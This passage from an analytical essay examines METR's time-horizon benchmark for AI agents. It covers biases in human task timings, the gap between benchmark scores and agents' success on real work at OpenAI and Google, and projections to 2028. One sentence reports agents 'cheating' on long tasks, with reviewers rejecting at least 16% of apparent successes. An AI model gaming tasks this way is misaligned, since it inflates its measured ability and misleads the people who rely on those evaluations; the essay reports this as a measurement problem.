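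The public data cannot be used to test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need. Suppose a typical professional needs the recorded time for a one-minute task but twice the recorded time for a 16-hour one. The second task is then 11 doublings longer than the first instead of 10, so progress would have been about 10% faster than METR's figures indicate.

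The newest models are the hardest to measure because they solve almost all the test tasks, which is why METR warns about results above 16 hours. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

Because models fail so few of the tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered its time horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. Allowing for noise in the task lengths might lower the estimates by about 30%. If a series doubled six times in two years, lowering its last value by 30% would lengthen the doubling time only from 4.0 to 4.4 months.

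Cheating also inflates recorded success rates. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the supposed successes on tasks longer than eight hours. A model with a recorded success rate of 50% on those tasks would really succeed about 42% of the time.

The table gives a rough upper estimate of how much each problem could contribute to the faster growth since 2024, which was 2.2 times the rate over the whole period. The shares are calculated using logarithms.

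| Problem | Effect | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes | Ability follows almost the same path | Little |
| New tasks in 2026 | Doubling time since 2024 falls from 109 to 89 days | About a quarter |
| Errors in human times | Doubling time changes by less than 10% | Up to an eighth |
| Analysis choices near the limit of the tasks | Recent time horizons may be up to 30% too high | About a tenth |

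Even if all these effects worked in the same direction, they would explain only about half of the change. The new tasks may measure progress better than the old ones, in which case their contribution to the change isn't an error. The ECI and the mathematics index also sped up, and neither depends on how long people take to complete tasks. Most of the acceleration in 2024 was therefore probably real, at least for work that computers can check.

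### Benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. His evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, which have published success rates for AI agents on their own staff's work. He estimates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores to METR's scale gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, these gaps equal 18 to 19 months of progress.

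Some of the gap comes from different definitions of task length. METR times generally skilled people, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- to fourfold.

He also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% figure at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports large gains on longer tasks. The first two rows of the next table are OpenAI's estimates. The other rows come from fitting METR's S-shaped formula to those estimates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

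| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months. Naam and his critics can therefore both be right, because agents succeed much more often on long tasks but are still unreliable on short ones.

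The 80% figures are very rough because they are extrapolated far below the two groups of tasks. METR (2026) warns of a similar problem with its own 80% time horizons. Its formula has only two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% figure. Suppose a model's 50% time horizon rises from 64 minutes to 128 while β, the steepness of the curve, falls from 1 to 0.5. Its 80% time horizon drops from 24 minutes to 19, even if the model has become no worse at short tasks.

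High success rates are also sensitive to bad instructions. If 15% of requests are too ambiguous for anyone to complete, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's data for such requests and for faulty tools, and says that different adjustments don't change his conclusions much.

The 50% figures are a safer comparison. METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data. The 2.2 hours is close to what METR originally measured for GPT-5 in August 2025, 14 months earlier. If task lengths keep doubling every five months in real work and every 3.6 months on the benchmark, the lag will grow. That comparison is uncertain because researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may assign harder ones as the agents improve.

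Success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore raise or lower the overall success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses differences METR had already listed between its tasks and ordinary jobs. A computer can score every task, none requires working with other agents, few involve limited resources, and few punish mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

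That conclusion goes too far, given how quickly success has risen on OpenAI's own work. But Witkin's list helps explain why benchmark scores rise faster than practical ability. WeirdML, which strictly limits attempts, was the one measure in Epoch AI's study that did not accelerate. METR's November update also includes tasks that require judgement, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

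METR found that time horizons vary by orders of magnitude across domains. A forecast for software is therefore a poor guide to the level of performance in a field such as self-driving, and a forecaster needs separate data for each field.

### Projections for 2027 and 2028

The next table projects the time horizon forward from 27 hours in November 2026 at three rates: METR's latest estimate, the rate implied by OpenAI's internal results, and the original seven-month trend.

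| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 | Reaches a month of work (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | September 2027 |
| 5 months | 140 hours | 750 hours | December 2027 |
| 7 months | 90 hours | 290 hours | June 2028 |

According to Ge and colleagues, METR predicted in March 2025 that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. At all three rates, AI would reach tasks of that length well before 2030, but succeeding at 50% of benchmark tasks is much easier than automating the work.

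For one year ahead, the 3.6-month doubling time is a reasonable basis for the central forecast, because it uses the latest data and METR has seen no slowdown. The range should at least include the forecast from the seven-month doubling time, which is one third as high, and allow for further acceleration, since AI may be speeding up its own development. Two years ahead, forecasts from the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of nine, and slower growth in compute could lengthen the doubling time before then.

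Uncertainty about today's level matters less over that period. If the true time horizon is higher or lower than 27 hours by a factor of 2.3, every date moves by a little over four months in the fastest row and by more than eight months in the slowest.

If OpenAI's agents had a 50% time horizon of 2.2 hours on real work in October 2026, and that horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 27 hours around April 2028. This projection is much less certain than the benchmark trend because it relies on only two dates and one company. But because it uses data on real work, it is a better starting point for predicting how much research can be handed over to agents.

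The longer forecasts may be difficult to check. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that anyone can easily extend the benchmark beyond tasks of about 30 hours, and timing several people on a month-long task is slow and expensive. They also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length. Anyone who forecasts a time horizon for 2028 should specify the set of tasks, the success rate and the method for estimating human times, because a later change in any of these could affect whether the forecast turns out to be right.
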